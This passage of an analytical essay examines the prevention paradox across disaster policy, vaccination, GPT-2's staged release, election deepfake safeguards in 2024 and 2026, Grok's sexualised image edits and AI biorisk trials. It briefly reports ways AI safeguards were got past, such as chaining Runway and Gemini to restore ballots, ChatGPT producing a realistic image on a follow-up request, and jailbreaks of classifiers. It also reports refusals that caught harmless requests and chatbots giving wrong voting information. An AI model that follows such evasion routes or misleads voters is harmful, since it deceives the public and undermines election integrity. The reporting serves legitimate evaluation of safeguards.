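Sweden is the closest available comparison. By July 2020 its death rate was about five times Denmark's and more than ten times Norway's, which suggests that earlier and stricter measures saved lives. But only about 0.05% of Swedes had died, a small fraction of the model's 0.8%. Sweden did have some restrictions, and many Swedes stayed at home voluntarily. Over the three years to the end of 2022, its excess mortality was among the lowest in Europe. Defenders of restrictions can therefore cite accurate figures from the first few months, while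 opponents can cite equally accurate figures for the three years.

The ozone simulations could avoid most of this trouble because bad news doesn't affect how chlorine behaves. In an epidemic, people respond to the news, and their behaviour determines the outcome from the first week.

### What voters reward

Natural disasters happen often enough for researchers to test statistically how the public treats prevention. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending with presidential election results in more than 3,000 American counties from 1988 to 2004. They examined changes within each county over time and removed national swings, so a county that always votes Republican or floods every few years does not distort the result.

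Relief spending after disasters won votes for the president's party. When it rose from $1 to $10 per person in a county, the party's vote share there rose by about 0.77 percentage points, at a cost of about $27,000 per extra vote. Spending on preparedness, such as flood defences, had no detectable effect on votes. The government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

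Healy and Malhotra's best-known estimate is that each dollar spent on preparedness saves about $15. They found that 1% more preparedness spending reduced damage over the next four-year election cycle by 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so this reduction was worth about $49 million. The extra spending cost about $6.7 million, so each dollar saved about $7.37 in one cycle. Including the savings in later cycles, with allowances for interest and for wear on the flood defences, doubles this to about $15. The margin of error runs from roughly $3 to $27, though even $3 would justify spending more. The estimate is also an average, and the next project is probably less valuable than the ones already built.

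Voters may ignore preparedness spending, despite its usefulness, because they cannot see what a disaster would have done without it. Healy and Malhotra consider this explanation, which is the prevention paradox, but did not test it directly. They found evidence against some other explanations, such as voters forgetting what happened early in a president's term. Their results also suggest that the prevention paradox is not the only reason. Relief won votes only when it went directly to individuals, for example as compensation to farmers for lost crops. Grants for clearing debris won none, although everyone in the county could see the debris. Preparedness may therefore be unpopular partly because it is a public good rather than a payment to individuals. Healy and Malhotra could not test this properly, because only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals.

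Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the common conclusion that voters don't want prevention. In their two large national surveys, most Americans supported spending more on it, even if that meant higher taxes or less relief, and preferred hypothetical candidates who did so. Respondents often mentioned prevention before the researchers did. Samples like these do not perfectly represent the population, and respondents don't have to pay for the prevention they support. But the researchers also found that ballot measures on disaster prevention, which do cost voters money, passed as often as other ballot measures.

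The two findings are consistent if voters value prevention but rarely hear who paid for it. Floods get news coverage that grants for drainage channels don't, so politicians may get no credit for a channel even from people who would have wanted it. Politicians may also misread their voters. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a summary of research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, reports that legislators typically believe the public cares more about help after a disaster. Officials who believe this can become less supportive of prevention even if the public's view of the danger hasn't changed.

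Information about the benefits does seem to help. Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, asked 2,618 Americans to divide a hypothetical $100 million between disaster preparation and relief. The median respondent gave 48% to preparation. People who had lived through a disaster did not allocate more to preparation than people who had not, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the public would support precautions if it had seen the harm. Randomly assigned information about the cost and effectiveness of prevention did shift answers in the expected direction. Respondents' general patience also predicted their support for prevention.

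In *Preventing Prevention* (2019), the political scientists Sean Gailmard and John Patty offer a formal model in which officials underinvest in prevention even though voters reason correctly. Officials know more than voters about whether a project is necessary, and some would spend money on it for corrupt reasons. In a simplified version with invented numbers, suppose one official in five is corrupt and one town in five needs a new levee. Honest officials build only where the levee is needed, while corrupt ones always build because a friend gets the contract. Honest officials then build levees in 16% of towns and corrupt ones in 20%, so when voters see a levee going up, the chance that their official is corrupt rises from 20% to about 56%. An official who builds nothing looks honest, so an honest official who wants to keep the job may leave a necessary levee unbuilt.

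Voters aren't as suspicious of relief, because after a flood everyone can see that people need help. The problem in this model is that voters can't check what the official knows, not that they mistake a quiet year for proof of safety. The model shows that underinvestment could arise this way, but whether it does is an empirical question. Gilens and colleagues found majority support for prevention even among people who distrust the government. If the model is right, outside experts who can confirm that the levee is necessary would help more than reminders of past floods.

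### Near misses and false alarms

In 2008, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, then at Georgetown University, published several experiments on near misses that tested more directly how people respond when a disaster fails to happen. In one, participants judged the manager of a spacecraft project. Some read that the mission had succeeded, some that it had failed because of a problem the manager had overlooked, and some that the same problem had occurred but chance had saved the mission. They rated the lucky manager almost as highly as the successful one and well above the failed one, although the lucky and failed managers had made the same decisions.

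In another experiment, participants had to decide whether to drive a Mars rover through a dust storm that might wreck it. All were given the same odds of damage, but those who also learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed were much more likely to drive on. This was a mistake, because the earlier escapes added no information about the next storm once the odds were known. Outside the laboratory, people aren't given the odds, so surviving several storms does teach them a little about how dangerous storms are. The experiments show that people can be too reassured by survival, but they don't measure how much reassurance is justified when the odds of a real hazard are unknown.

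Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin later found that the effect depends on how people think of the near miss. In scenarios about hurricanes, cruises and oil drilling, people took more risks afterwards if they thought of it as a disaster that didn't happen, and more precautions if they thought of it as one that almost happened. An engineer who can show a manager the payroll program crashing in a test is presenting the failure as a disaster that almost happened. The choices were all hypothetical, and in most of them luck had prevented the harm, whereas the prevention paradox is about harm that precautions prevented.

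The best field evidence concerns false alarms, mostly tornado warnings. About three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms, so people in tornado-prone areas have many chances to start ignoring them. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in places with different false alarm rates. An increase of one standard deviation in the rate, a typical difference between places, was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries. This is a large effect, and actual casualties are better evidence than what people say they would do. But the study could not observe whether anyone had ignored a warning, and places with many false alarms might have deadlier tornadoes for some other reason that the researchers' adjustments missed.

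Surveys have found less of a false-alarm effect. JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto (2019) questioned 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. Residents thought warnings were more accurate than they were, and their estimates of the false-alarm rate had no relation to the real rate in their county. People in counties with more false alarms were no less likely to say they took shelter. False alarms seem unlikely to wear down people who haven't noticed them, though respondents may have exaggerated their own prudence. Similarly, Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter (1998) asked South Carolina residents about two hurricanes in 1996 that had prompted evacuation orders and then come ashore elsewhere, and found that the first false alarm had little influence on who left for the second.

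This tolerance probably exists partly because the warning is easy to heed. Sheltering in a cellar takes ten minutes, and people in an area with tornadoes every spring have other evidence that the danger is real. Someone who closes a business for two months because of a threatened epidemic, and then sees no epidemic, has lost much more and may have no other evidence of the danger.

### When averted disasters erode support

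Childhood vaccination is a clearer case of support falling after a real success. In 1974 nearly 80% of Japanese children had the whooping cough vaccine, and the country recorded 393 cases and no deaths. Then two infants died shortly after vaccination, and the news frightened parents and doctors. By 1976 only about 10% of infants were getting the vaccine. In 1979 an epidemic caused more than 13,000 cases and 41 deaths. Eugene Gangarosa and colleagues reported in 1998 that whooping cough was 10 to 100 times more common in countries where movements against the vaccine had disrupted vaccination than in countries that had kept it up.

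Whooping cough vaccination in Japan collapsed only after deaths were reported among vaccinated children. The vaccine had kept cases low for years before that without a revolt. But hardly any parents had seen the disease by then, and the same deaths would probably have caused less alarm when it was killing thousands of children a year. Guillain-Barré syndrome did similar damage to the 1976 swine flu vaccination programme, when parents saw no swine flu because the epidemic never came. To parents, the two cases would have looked much the same.

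A disaster elsewhere can restore support for prevention, at least briefly. Experts had warned for years that the levees in California's Central Valley might fail. In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, 64% of Californian voters approved $4.1 billion for flood control, and the official ballot argument for the measure mentioned Katrina. Healy and Malhotra think such effects fade. They cite surveys in which 30% of New Orleans residents named levee and pump repairs among their top two priorities in 2006, but only 2% named flood protection as their top concern in 2008. The two questions were different, and engineers had been repairing levees in the meantime, so some of the drop was reasonable.

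This evidence backs a limited version of the premise that successful precautions lose support. The loss is likely to be greatest when a precaution has visible, continuing costs, when nobody can point to the same danger doing harm elsewhere, and when its funding must be found again every year. A precaution that people barely notice, or one with its own source of funds, can survive a long quiet period even if most people have forgotten its purpose. Forgetting also does not necessarily mean that people stop believing in the danger. Many of the voters and officials in these studies would have agreed that floods and epidemics were dangerous but wanted to spend the money on something else.

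## Fake text and images, from GPT-2 to the elections of 2024 and 2026

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue whatever text a user typed. Given two sentences about a herd of unicorns in the Andes, it produced a fluent news story that quoted a scientist who did not exist. OpenAI at first released only a small version, with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). It withheld the full version, with 1.5 billion, because it feared people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. Nine months later, having found little misuse, it released the full version. Companies have since held back other models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. People still argue about whether OpenAI was prudent or silly in 2019.

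### The nine months of GPT-2

OpenAI published a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters in May 2019, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI explained that the gaps gave it time to weigh the risks of each size before releasing the next. In August, OpenAI (2019) said malicious use of the 774-million version could still change its plan for releasing the full model.

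Outside partners did some of the testing. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found GPT-2's text. The three larger versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10, and because the last increase was so small, OpenAI became more willing to publish the full model. Extremism researchers at the Middlebury Institute retrained GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material and showed in the laboratory that it could generate propaganda for each ideology.

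OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" when it published the full GPT-2 model. It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no working code or actual cases. It admitted that it could not know of every threat, and machine-written text is hard to spot. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's output. If it also wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, then in a collection of 100,000 articles, 100 of them by GPT-2, it would flag 95 of GPT-2's articles and about 5,000 written by people. Only about one flagged article in 50 would be GPT-2's.

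Meanwhile, other researchers were trying to build their own copies, and several succeeded in whole or in part, according to CSET. One of them, Conor Leahy, announced that he would publish his copy in defiance of OpenAI but later changed his mind. In August, two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a model of the same size. So for roughly the last ten weeks that OpenAI withheld its model, anyone could download a similar one.

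The case that OpenAI overreacted rests on what happened after November 2019, when anyone could download the full GPT-2 model. If the delay had been holding back a wave of fake text, the wave should have come then, and nobody reported one. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan give a later example in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. When Meta released LLaMA, a far more powerful model, in 2023, news outlets again reported fears of a deluge, but Kapoor and Narayanan have seen no evidence of large-scale voter persuasion with it. OpenAI now partly agrees with the critics. Its 2025 post *How we think about safety and alignment* describes its treatment of GPT-2 as "outsized caution" and explains that the company then expected advanced AI to arrive in one sudden jump and was using weak systems to practise for it.

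Miles Brundage, who worked on the GPT-2 release and later led policy research at OpenAI, rejected that account. He said on X that none of the caution had depended on expecting a sudden jump, and that many security experts had thanked the company at the time (Fortune, 2025). He has granted that publishing everything at once would probably have been fine, but he thinks people should judge the decision by what OpenAI knew when it made it. He worries that OpenAI's post sets a standard under which a company keeps releasing models unless it has "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers". Zvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, quotes an earlier wording of the post, which called the caution "disproportionate". Zvi thinks that people who conclude OpenAI merely looked silly, without working out exactly why the decision was a mistake, will be too late when a model really is dangerous.

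No disaster followed when the delay ended, so the delay did not prevent one and the prevention paradox does not apply. Brundage's point still holds, because a precaution can be reasonable even if it turns out to have been unnecessary. The delay also did little harm. Researchers who were not among OpenAI's partners waited nine months for the full model, whereas the 1976 swine flu vaccination campaign paralysed some people.

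The fear of fake news was also premature rather than absurd. OpenAI wrote in 2019 that misuse would become more likely as generated text became more reliable. In October 2026 it reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories with small and medium-sized news outlets. Legitimate outlets published some of them. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, presents the case as an encouraging example of a company catching abuse.

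### The warnings and safeguards of 2024

More than 60 countries held national elections in 2024, and many people expected deepfakes to disrupt them. A deepfake is an AI-made image, recording or video that imitates a real person or event. In January of that year, the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe short-term global risk. The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) reports that experts had called the American presidential vote the "first AI election" and warned of fabricated evidence of fraud. *Mindless Reply* (2024), an essay in the Columbia Journalism Review, reports that journalists had been alarmed since the spring of 2023, but argues that people's weakness for gossip is the bigger problem.

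The first well-known case came that January, when New Hampshire voters got phone calls from what sounded like President Biden, asking them not to vote in the primary. A street magician from New Orleans had made the recording in 20 minutes for $1, according to PolitiFact. Regulators imposed a $6 million fine on the political consultant who had hired him.

On 16 February, at the Munich Security Conference, 20 companies promised to take "reasonable precautions" against such fakes. The signatories included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and X (PBS, *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI*, 2024), and their number later rose to 27. The accord covered AI-made audio, video and images that deceptively imitate candidates or officials, or that mislead people about when, where and how to vote. It did not cover text, the subject of the GPT-2 dispute.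 Its eight commitments included testing models for election risks, labelling AI content, detecting deceptive fakes and telling the public what the companies had done. Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, told Governing that even full compliance would slow the deceptive use of AI but not "save" the election. He noted that the accord left out unsecured open-source models.

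Companies also set their own rules. OpenAI blocked its image generator from depicting candidates. Google and OpenAI stopped their chatbots from answering many election questions, though Perplexity kept answering them and claimed its product was highly accurate. Meta and TikTok labelled AI images. In August OpenAI banned the accounts of an Iranian group that had used ChatGPT to write articles about the American campaign. Most of the group's social media posts had received few or no likes.

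The outcome was much milder than the warnings. In December 2024 Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers had rated during the year's major elections. The figure is limited because fact-checkers see a small share of posts and can count as AI only what they recognise. But even the Brennan Center, which thinks the danger is real, knew of no direct evidence that AI disinformation had changed the result of any major election.

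### What 250,000 refusals measure

OpenAI reported that ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for images of Donald Trump, Kamala Harris, J.D. Vance, Joe Biden and Tim Walz in the month before the 2024 American election. Meta reported 590,000 refusals for the same five people. These numbers are the closest thing to a count of blocked attempts, but they don't show how many deepfakes voters would otherwise have seen.

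But the rule depended on who was in the picture, regardless of whether the user meant to deceive anyone, so a request for Harris on a surfboard for a birthday card counted the same as a request for a fake photograph of her arrest. Someone who reworded a refused request three times added four to the total. Many users who really wanted the picture could get it from another tool, and most pictures posted online reach almost nobody.

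Estimating how many fakes the refusals prevented requires several guesses. The table shows two invented sets of guesses, both starting from OpenAI's figure.

| | Low guess | High guess |
|---|---|---|
| Refused requests | 250,000 | 250,000 |
| Different images wanted, at two attempts each | 125,000 | 125,000 |
| Images meant to deceive | 1%: 1,250 | 10%: 12,500 |
| Images that users did not then make elsewhere | 20%: 250 | 80%: 10,000 |
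| Images that would have found an audience | 2%: 5 | 10%: 1,000 |

The same number of refusals could mean that five deceptions were prevented, or a thousand. The number prevented could be even higher, because people who knew that ChatGPT would refuse may never have asked. OpenAI could have narrowed the range by reading a random sample of the refused requests and publishing how many looked deceptive, but it gave only the total.

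### How well the safeguards held

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that monitors online abuse, tested four image generators in early 2024, just after companies had signed the Munich accord. It requested 160 images supporting false claims about the election and got a convincing one 41% of the time. The tools from OpenAI and Microsoft refused every request for an image of a candidate but refused far fewer requests for things like discarded ballots. Midjourney, which had not signed the accord, failed 65% of the tests. In May the group asked six voice-cloning tools to imitate politicians making false statements, and 80% of the 240 attempts produced a convincing clip. Infobae's *ChatGPT fabricó imágenes falsas de candidatos al Congreso de Estados Unidos* (2026) mentions the 2024 image tests as an early warning that OpenAI's and Microsoft's tools could break the companies'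 own rules.

Testers who want a tool to fail are more persistent than most users, and some companies tightened their rules afterwards, including Midjourney, which began blocking images of Biden and Trump in March. Even so, someone who wanted a fake photograph of ballot fraud in the spring of 2024 could get one from a well-known company within a few attempts.

It is harder to say how far companies kept the accord, because they reported on their own compliance. Six months after the signing, policymakers and experts told CyberScoop, for *Tech giants reveal plans to combat AI-fueled election antics*, that firms had met some commitments, missed others, and not been open enough about either. The fullest assessment is the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), which compared the eight commitments with what companies had told a senator, the accord's website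 and the Brennan Center. About 85% of the signatories answered the senator, but fewer than half sent anything to either of the others. On average the companies addressed only about two thirds of their commitments. X told the senator that its safety teams "remain alert" but named no specific measure. The accord gave outsiders no way to check these claims, so the Brennan Center took them at face value. Its ratings therefore measure how much companies reported, and a firm that did a lot but reported little would score badly.

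Safeguards existed in 2024, but they did not block every attempt to make fakes. If they had been the main reason fakes were not more widespread, many more should still have appeared. This suggests that something else limited the number of fakes, though an imperfect safeguard can still discourage people who give up after one refusal.

### Cheap fakes and willing audiences

Kapoor and Narayanan looked for that limit in 78 known uses of AI in elections around the world in 2024, which Wired had collected. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. Some were parodies, and in others a candidate was openly using AI, like the Californian with laryngitis who typed messages for a clone of his voice to read. For the 39 deceptive cases, they estimated what it would have cost to hire an actor, a voice impersonator or someone good at Photoshop to make the same content without AI. None would have cost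 more than a few hundred dollars.

People made far more fakes without AI than with it. Among the false claims about the American election that the News Literacy Project documented, these "cheap fakes" outnumbered AI ones by seven to one. In Bangladesh the ratio was more than 20 to one. Someone slowed down a recording of Harris to make her sound drunk. Someone else cut the word "not" from a video of the Indian opposition leader Rahul Gandhi, so that he seemed to predict his opponent's victory. The two biggest falsehoods of the last weeks before the American vote were about immigrants eating pets and about hurricane relief, and the security expert Bruce Schneier told PolitiFact that AI had driven neither.

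Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that making false stories cheaper to produce changes little, because they were already cheap. Getting people to see and believe a false story is harder, and most of those who believe it already agreed with its message. Kapoor and Narayanan add that this reasoning may fit best in close races where two strong parties already reach every voter.

Romania's 2024 presidential election is some evidence that distribution is important. In December the country's constitutional court annulled the first round after intelligence officials described a covert TikTok campaign for an obscure candidate. The campaign relied on coordinated accounts and paid influencers and did not need a convincing deepfake.

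The review covers only fakes that somebody made and somebody else noticed, so its 78 cases cannot show what blocked users would have made. A German Marshall Fund database lists 133 cases over a slightly longer period, and many more may have gone unrecorded. Comparing the cost of one fake with and without AI also leaves out volume. A few hundred dollars per fake is trivial for a campaign, but it would stop a bored teenager and almost anyone who wanted ten thousand different versions. Still, few people seem to have tried to make that many, even with AI available at $1 a clip.

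*Generative Propaganda* (2025) offers an alternative to cost, quality and distribution as explanations for the shortage of deceptive fakes. It found that influencers, political consultants and other creators often made their use of AI obvious, or used it to promote someone instead of attacking a rival, because deception could bring them legal trouble or hurt their reputation. If this is right, prevention did play some part, but through courts and public opinion more than through chatbots. The $6 million fine may be one reason why nobody repeated the Biden robocall.

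### Open image models and Grok

Image tools that did not refuse requests are the most useful comparison for the refusals of 2024. Stability AI had planned to release its image model Stable Diffusion gradually in 2022, starting with a version on its own servers. Somebody leaked the model's weights 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). After that, anyone with a good gaming computer could run the model and switch off its filter. Better open-weight models followed, so ChatGPT's refusals did little to hinder a moderately skilled forger during the 2024 campaigns.

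A second comparator, the chatbot Grok, took no skill to use. In August 2024, less than three months before the American election, Musk's company xAI gave Grok an image generator with very few limits. Within days, paying users of X were posting realistic pictures of Trump and Harris in scenes that OpenAI's tool would have blocked. Grok was part of X, so the pictures were easier than usual to spread. X had also signed the Munich accord. In July, Musk had shared a video that used a cloned voice of Harris, without a label, and it received more than 100 million views. Researchers have not shown that any of this changed votes.

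These comparators still had some protection, because Facebook, YouTube and TikTok could remove or label a fake made with an open model, and election officials could deny it. They are therefore good evidence that refusals by image generators did little to keep election harm small, but much weaker evidence about the effect of the platforms' rules. X, which had cut back its moderation, comes closest to a comparator for those rules, but its users also read news elsewhere.

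Grok then became the clearest case of weak limits followed by large-scale harm, though not to elections. In late December 2025, X users found that they could reply to a woman's photograph and have Grok edit it to show her in a bikini or less. The result appeared publicly under her post. After Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini on 31 December, use rose sharply. The New York Times counted 4.4 million images from Grok's X account in nine days, up from about 300,000 in the previous nine, and estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million sexualised women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Its researchers sampled images without seeing the requests behind them, so its total probably includes some pictures of invented people or of the users themselves.

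Several governments opened investigations, and Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok. In the second week of January X restricted the feature to paying subscribers and then said that Grok would no longer edit real people into revealing clothing. The number of images fell steeply after the first restriction, though boredom may explain part of the fall, since the craze had begun with a joke. Wired had reported in December that users could also get Google's and OpenAI's chatbots to make bikini edits, but no rival tool produced anything like millions of such images in public within days. So the danger of sexualised images of real people was real, and company safeguards had been holding much of it back.

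The same reasoning does not work for elections. A sexualised picture of a schoolgirl hurts her even if only her classmates see it and they all know it is fake. A fake photograph of ballot fraud does its main damage only if many people see it, believe it, and then vote differently or stop trusting the result. Before these tools existed, convincingly undressing a stranger in a photograph took skill or a specialised app, and most people did not bother, but a political liar could always put a false caption on an old photograph. A refusal therefore removes most of the opportunity to make sexualised images but very little of the opportunity to mislead voters. Grok had loose limits in both 2024 and 2026. It did no measurable damage to the 2024 election, but it flooded X with sexualised images in 2026. Kapoor and Narayanan anticipated this distinction, describing non-consensual images as a real danger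 that their argument about political misinformation did not cover.

### The American midterms of 2026

By the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, AI fakes were better and far more common, so the vote tested the same question again. Researchers at the Brennan Center tested the safeguards on AI tools from February to August. Six chatbots consistently refused to endorse false claims about rigged machines or illegal voters, even under pressure. But the image, video and audio tools all made convincing fakes, including a raid on a voter registration drive and a government memo reporting millions of ineligible voters. Most chatbots then failed to recognise the fakes, sometimes including their own.

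One of their examples shows how a single company's safeguard can be undone with another company's tool. A tool from the video company Runway produced a picture of someone tampering with mail ballots, but replaced the ballots with ordinary letters. The researchers then used Google's Gemini to put the ballots back.

Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, repeated the tests on six image generators in October and found real improvement at only one company. Gemini had stopped putting a visible watermark on its images. Meta's tool produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April. A new California law required companies to put digital labels in AI images, but Ahmed (2026) reported in *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* that most chatbots did not check for them.

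OpenAI was the company that improved. Its new rule turned requests for scenes of election interference into cartoons, on the theory that nobody mistakes a drawing for evidence. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT has a clever new way to fight back against election deepfakes* (2026) reports two requests for a photograph of ballot-stuffing, both of which produced an illustration. Clubic's *Face aux deepfakes électoraux, OpenAI mise sur une parade inattendue* describes a French test in which ChatGPT first drew an official stuffing a ballot box in a town hall, then supplied a realistic version when the user asked for one. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, asked OpenAI's newest generator for incriminating pictures of 20 real candidates and got 16 of them, including one of a Senate candidate at a party with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Infobae suggests that NewsGuard's results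 differ from the Brennan Center's because NewsGuard asked about named people and the Brennan Center asked for scenes of fraud. If so, OpenAI had become better at blocking scenes of fraud, which its tools allowed in 2024, but worse at blocking fake pictures of real people, which they refused then.

Campaigns also used AI openly and on a new scale. The Standard's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of US midterm elections* (2026) reported that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found only $50,000 of spending on AI ads in the 2024 cycle. Its estimate for 2026 reached at least $187 million. The researchers counted any ad they could identify as "generated or enhanced" by AI, and they think they missed many, according to AFP's *AI political ads warp reality ahead of US midterms*. In one ad, Texas Senate candidate James Talarico appears to write "let there be six genders"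 in a Bible with crayons.

Strategists from both parties thought the ads had made little difference, according to KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026). A Democratic strategist blamed their absurdity, and a Republican strategist said he had found none of them memorable. More than 90% of the money supported Republicans, who lost both houses of Congress, and Talarico won. None of this measures the effect of the ads, because voters usually turn against the president's party in midterms and Republicans might have lost more seats without them. Measuring it would require comparing similar districts that did and did not receive the ads, or showing the ads to randomly chosen voters. The first reports after the election cite no such study.

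Counts of falsehoods fit the view that liars rarely need AI, though less closely than in 2024. Of 30 viral false claims about the midterms that NewsGuard identified between February and October, seven (23%) used AI images. That is far above Meta's 1%, but Meta counted everything its fact-checkers rated and NewsGuard counted only the most prominent claims, so comparing the two doesn't reveal a trend. After the vote, NewsGuard's *Voter Data Twisted as Proof of Fraud* (2026) named its false claim of the week, that Democrats must have cheated because they had lost 2.1 million registered voters since 2024. The figures were real but covered 2020 to 2024, so misdating them was enough to create the rumour.

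Fake accounts struggled to find an audience, as they had in 2024. Cyabra, which sells social media monitoring, examined 274,000 posts about six races and judged that about one in nine came from inauthentic accounts, some of which people ran by hand. But real users received 99.8% of the views on X, according to UA.News' *Fake bots targeted candidates in five U.S. states* (2026).

Counts of this kind would not include some possible harm. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told AFP that people believing the fakes may be less of a worry than people starting to doubt everything, including genuine recordings. In a survey by the University of California San Diego, 61% of Americans were concerned that deepfakes had affected the election. That concern may come from the fakes they saw or from the warnings they read, and the survey results do not show which.

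Chatbots also misled voters without anyone intending it. Researchers put questions about the midterms to seven popular AI services in October, and 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). About 6% could have caused someone to miss a deadline or go to vote on the wrong day. Anthropic's Claude gave wrong or outdated voting information about a third of the time, and for one Michigan district it gave registration deadlines that were later than the real ones. Anthropic replied that some of its safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers had used Claude through its developer interface, but the researchers say the ordinary website gave comparable results. Nobody knows how many people could not vote because they relied on a wrong answer from a chatbot.

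## Biological weapons: whether the blocked models were dangerous

Hardly anyone can make a biological weapon, so a chatbot's refusal to help with one could prevent far more harm than its refusal to make a fake photograph, which anyone can make without a chatbot. But the refusal prevents harm only if the model's help would have been useful.

Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reported that nobody had carried out a biological attack with AI help by early 2026. In October Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* found no public evidence that an AI agent had started a weapons project on its own, a narrower claim that leaves out people who ask a chatbot for advice. Neither article could rule out a secret attempt, or one that failed before anyone noticed.

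### What the companies blocked, and when

Until 2025 Anthropic, like its rivals, relied largely on training its models to refuse dangerous requests. In spring 2025, researchers gave AI models a difficult test of the practical troubleshooting that virologists learn in the lab. Virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, and OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%, according to TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears*. OpenAI said it had added protections against biological misuse to its newest models, and xAI promised some for later versions of Grok.

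In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter rules. Separate programs called classifiers read each user's questions and the model's answers during the conversation, and block a narrow class of material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic aimed these measures at long chains of advice that would take someone through a whole project, and did not try to hide single facts that are easy to find elsewhere. It also pays outsiders to find "universal jailbreaks", tricks that reliably get past the classifiers, and trains new classifiers on imitations of them. More than 100 security controls protect the model's parameters, because a thief who copied them could run the model without the classifiers.

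OpenAI followed in July with ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks for a user. Fortune (2025) reported that it was the first product the company had rated "High" for biological risk, the rating for a model that could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. In August OpenAI gave the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same rating.

Neither company had shown that its model was that dangerous. Anthropic wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed the stricter rules, and that it might relax them if it did not. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent system card* says that the company lacked "definitive evidence" and was taking a precautionary approach, and OpenAI said the same about GPT-5. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, the companies tightened their safeguards in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help novices.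 The ratings reflect only this uncertainty, though people sometimes cite them as proof that the models were dangerous.

There were decent reasons to act on that uncertainty. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* rejects waiting for a biological attack before deciding how strong the safeguards should be. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, points out that classifiers probably take months to build, so a company that starts only after a trial has shown danger will be late. It separates when to start building safeguards from when they must work reliably. Neustadt and Fineberg drew much the same distinction for swine flu between making the vaccine and injecting everyone. Switching on a classifier early has far smaller downsides than a mass vaccination, though it blocks some legitimate questions from scientists.

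### Early trials with written plans

Whether the safeguards prevented anything depends on how much the models could help an attacker. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a RAND Corporation study, reports an experiment in which twelve teams of three played malicious groups and spent up to seven weeks planning an imaginary attack. Four teams had only the internet, and eight also had one of two chatbots from the summer of 2023. Experts scored each plan from 1 to 9 on both biology and practicality, then combined the scores so that a plan with a 9 and a 1 received a 3 instead of the ordinary average of 5. The teams with chatbots did not produce significantly better plans, and the experts judged no plan likely to succeed.

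The chatbots still had their safeguards. According to Walsh (2024) in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, some teams had trouble getting past them, so the researchers added a team with long experience of language models. That team scored almost twice as high as the comparable teams. The researchers attributed the higher score mainly to the team's members, who were also good at reading scientific papers. But a trial of models with safeguards cannot show whether a model is unhelpful because it lacks useful knowledge or because it refuses to answer.

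OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a trial that partly avoided this problem. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Everyone could use the internet, and half of each group also had GPT-4. The biologists with GPT-4 used a version that did not refuse risky questions. On a ten-point accuracy scale, the biologists with GPT-4 averaged 0.88 points higher than those without it, and the students with GPT-4 averaged 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant.

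Critics objected to OpenAI's threshold for statistical significance. Researchers who make many comparisons often require stronger evidence for each, because more comparisons make it likelier that one will look impressive by luck. Walsh notes that the result would have been significant without this correction. Even so, a gain of less than one point in a written exercise is small, and neither verdict supports much of a conclusion. With 25 biologists in each group, the study could have detected only a very large effect. The biologists' larger gain might reflect the absence of refusals or their ability to ask better questions.

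These trials suggest, but do not prove, that the models of 2023 could have given an attacker little help. The trials measured planning, the part of the work that chatbots are best at.

### Novices in a laboratory

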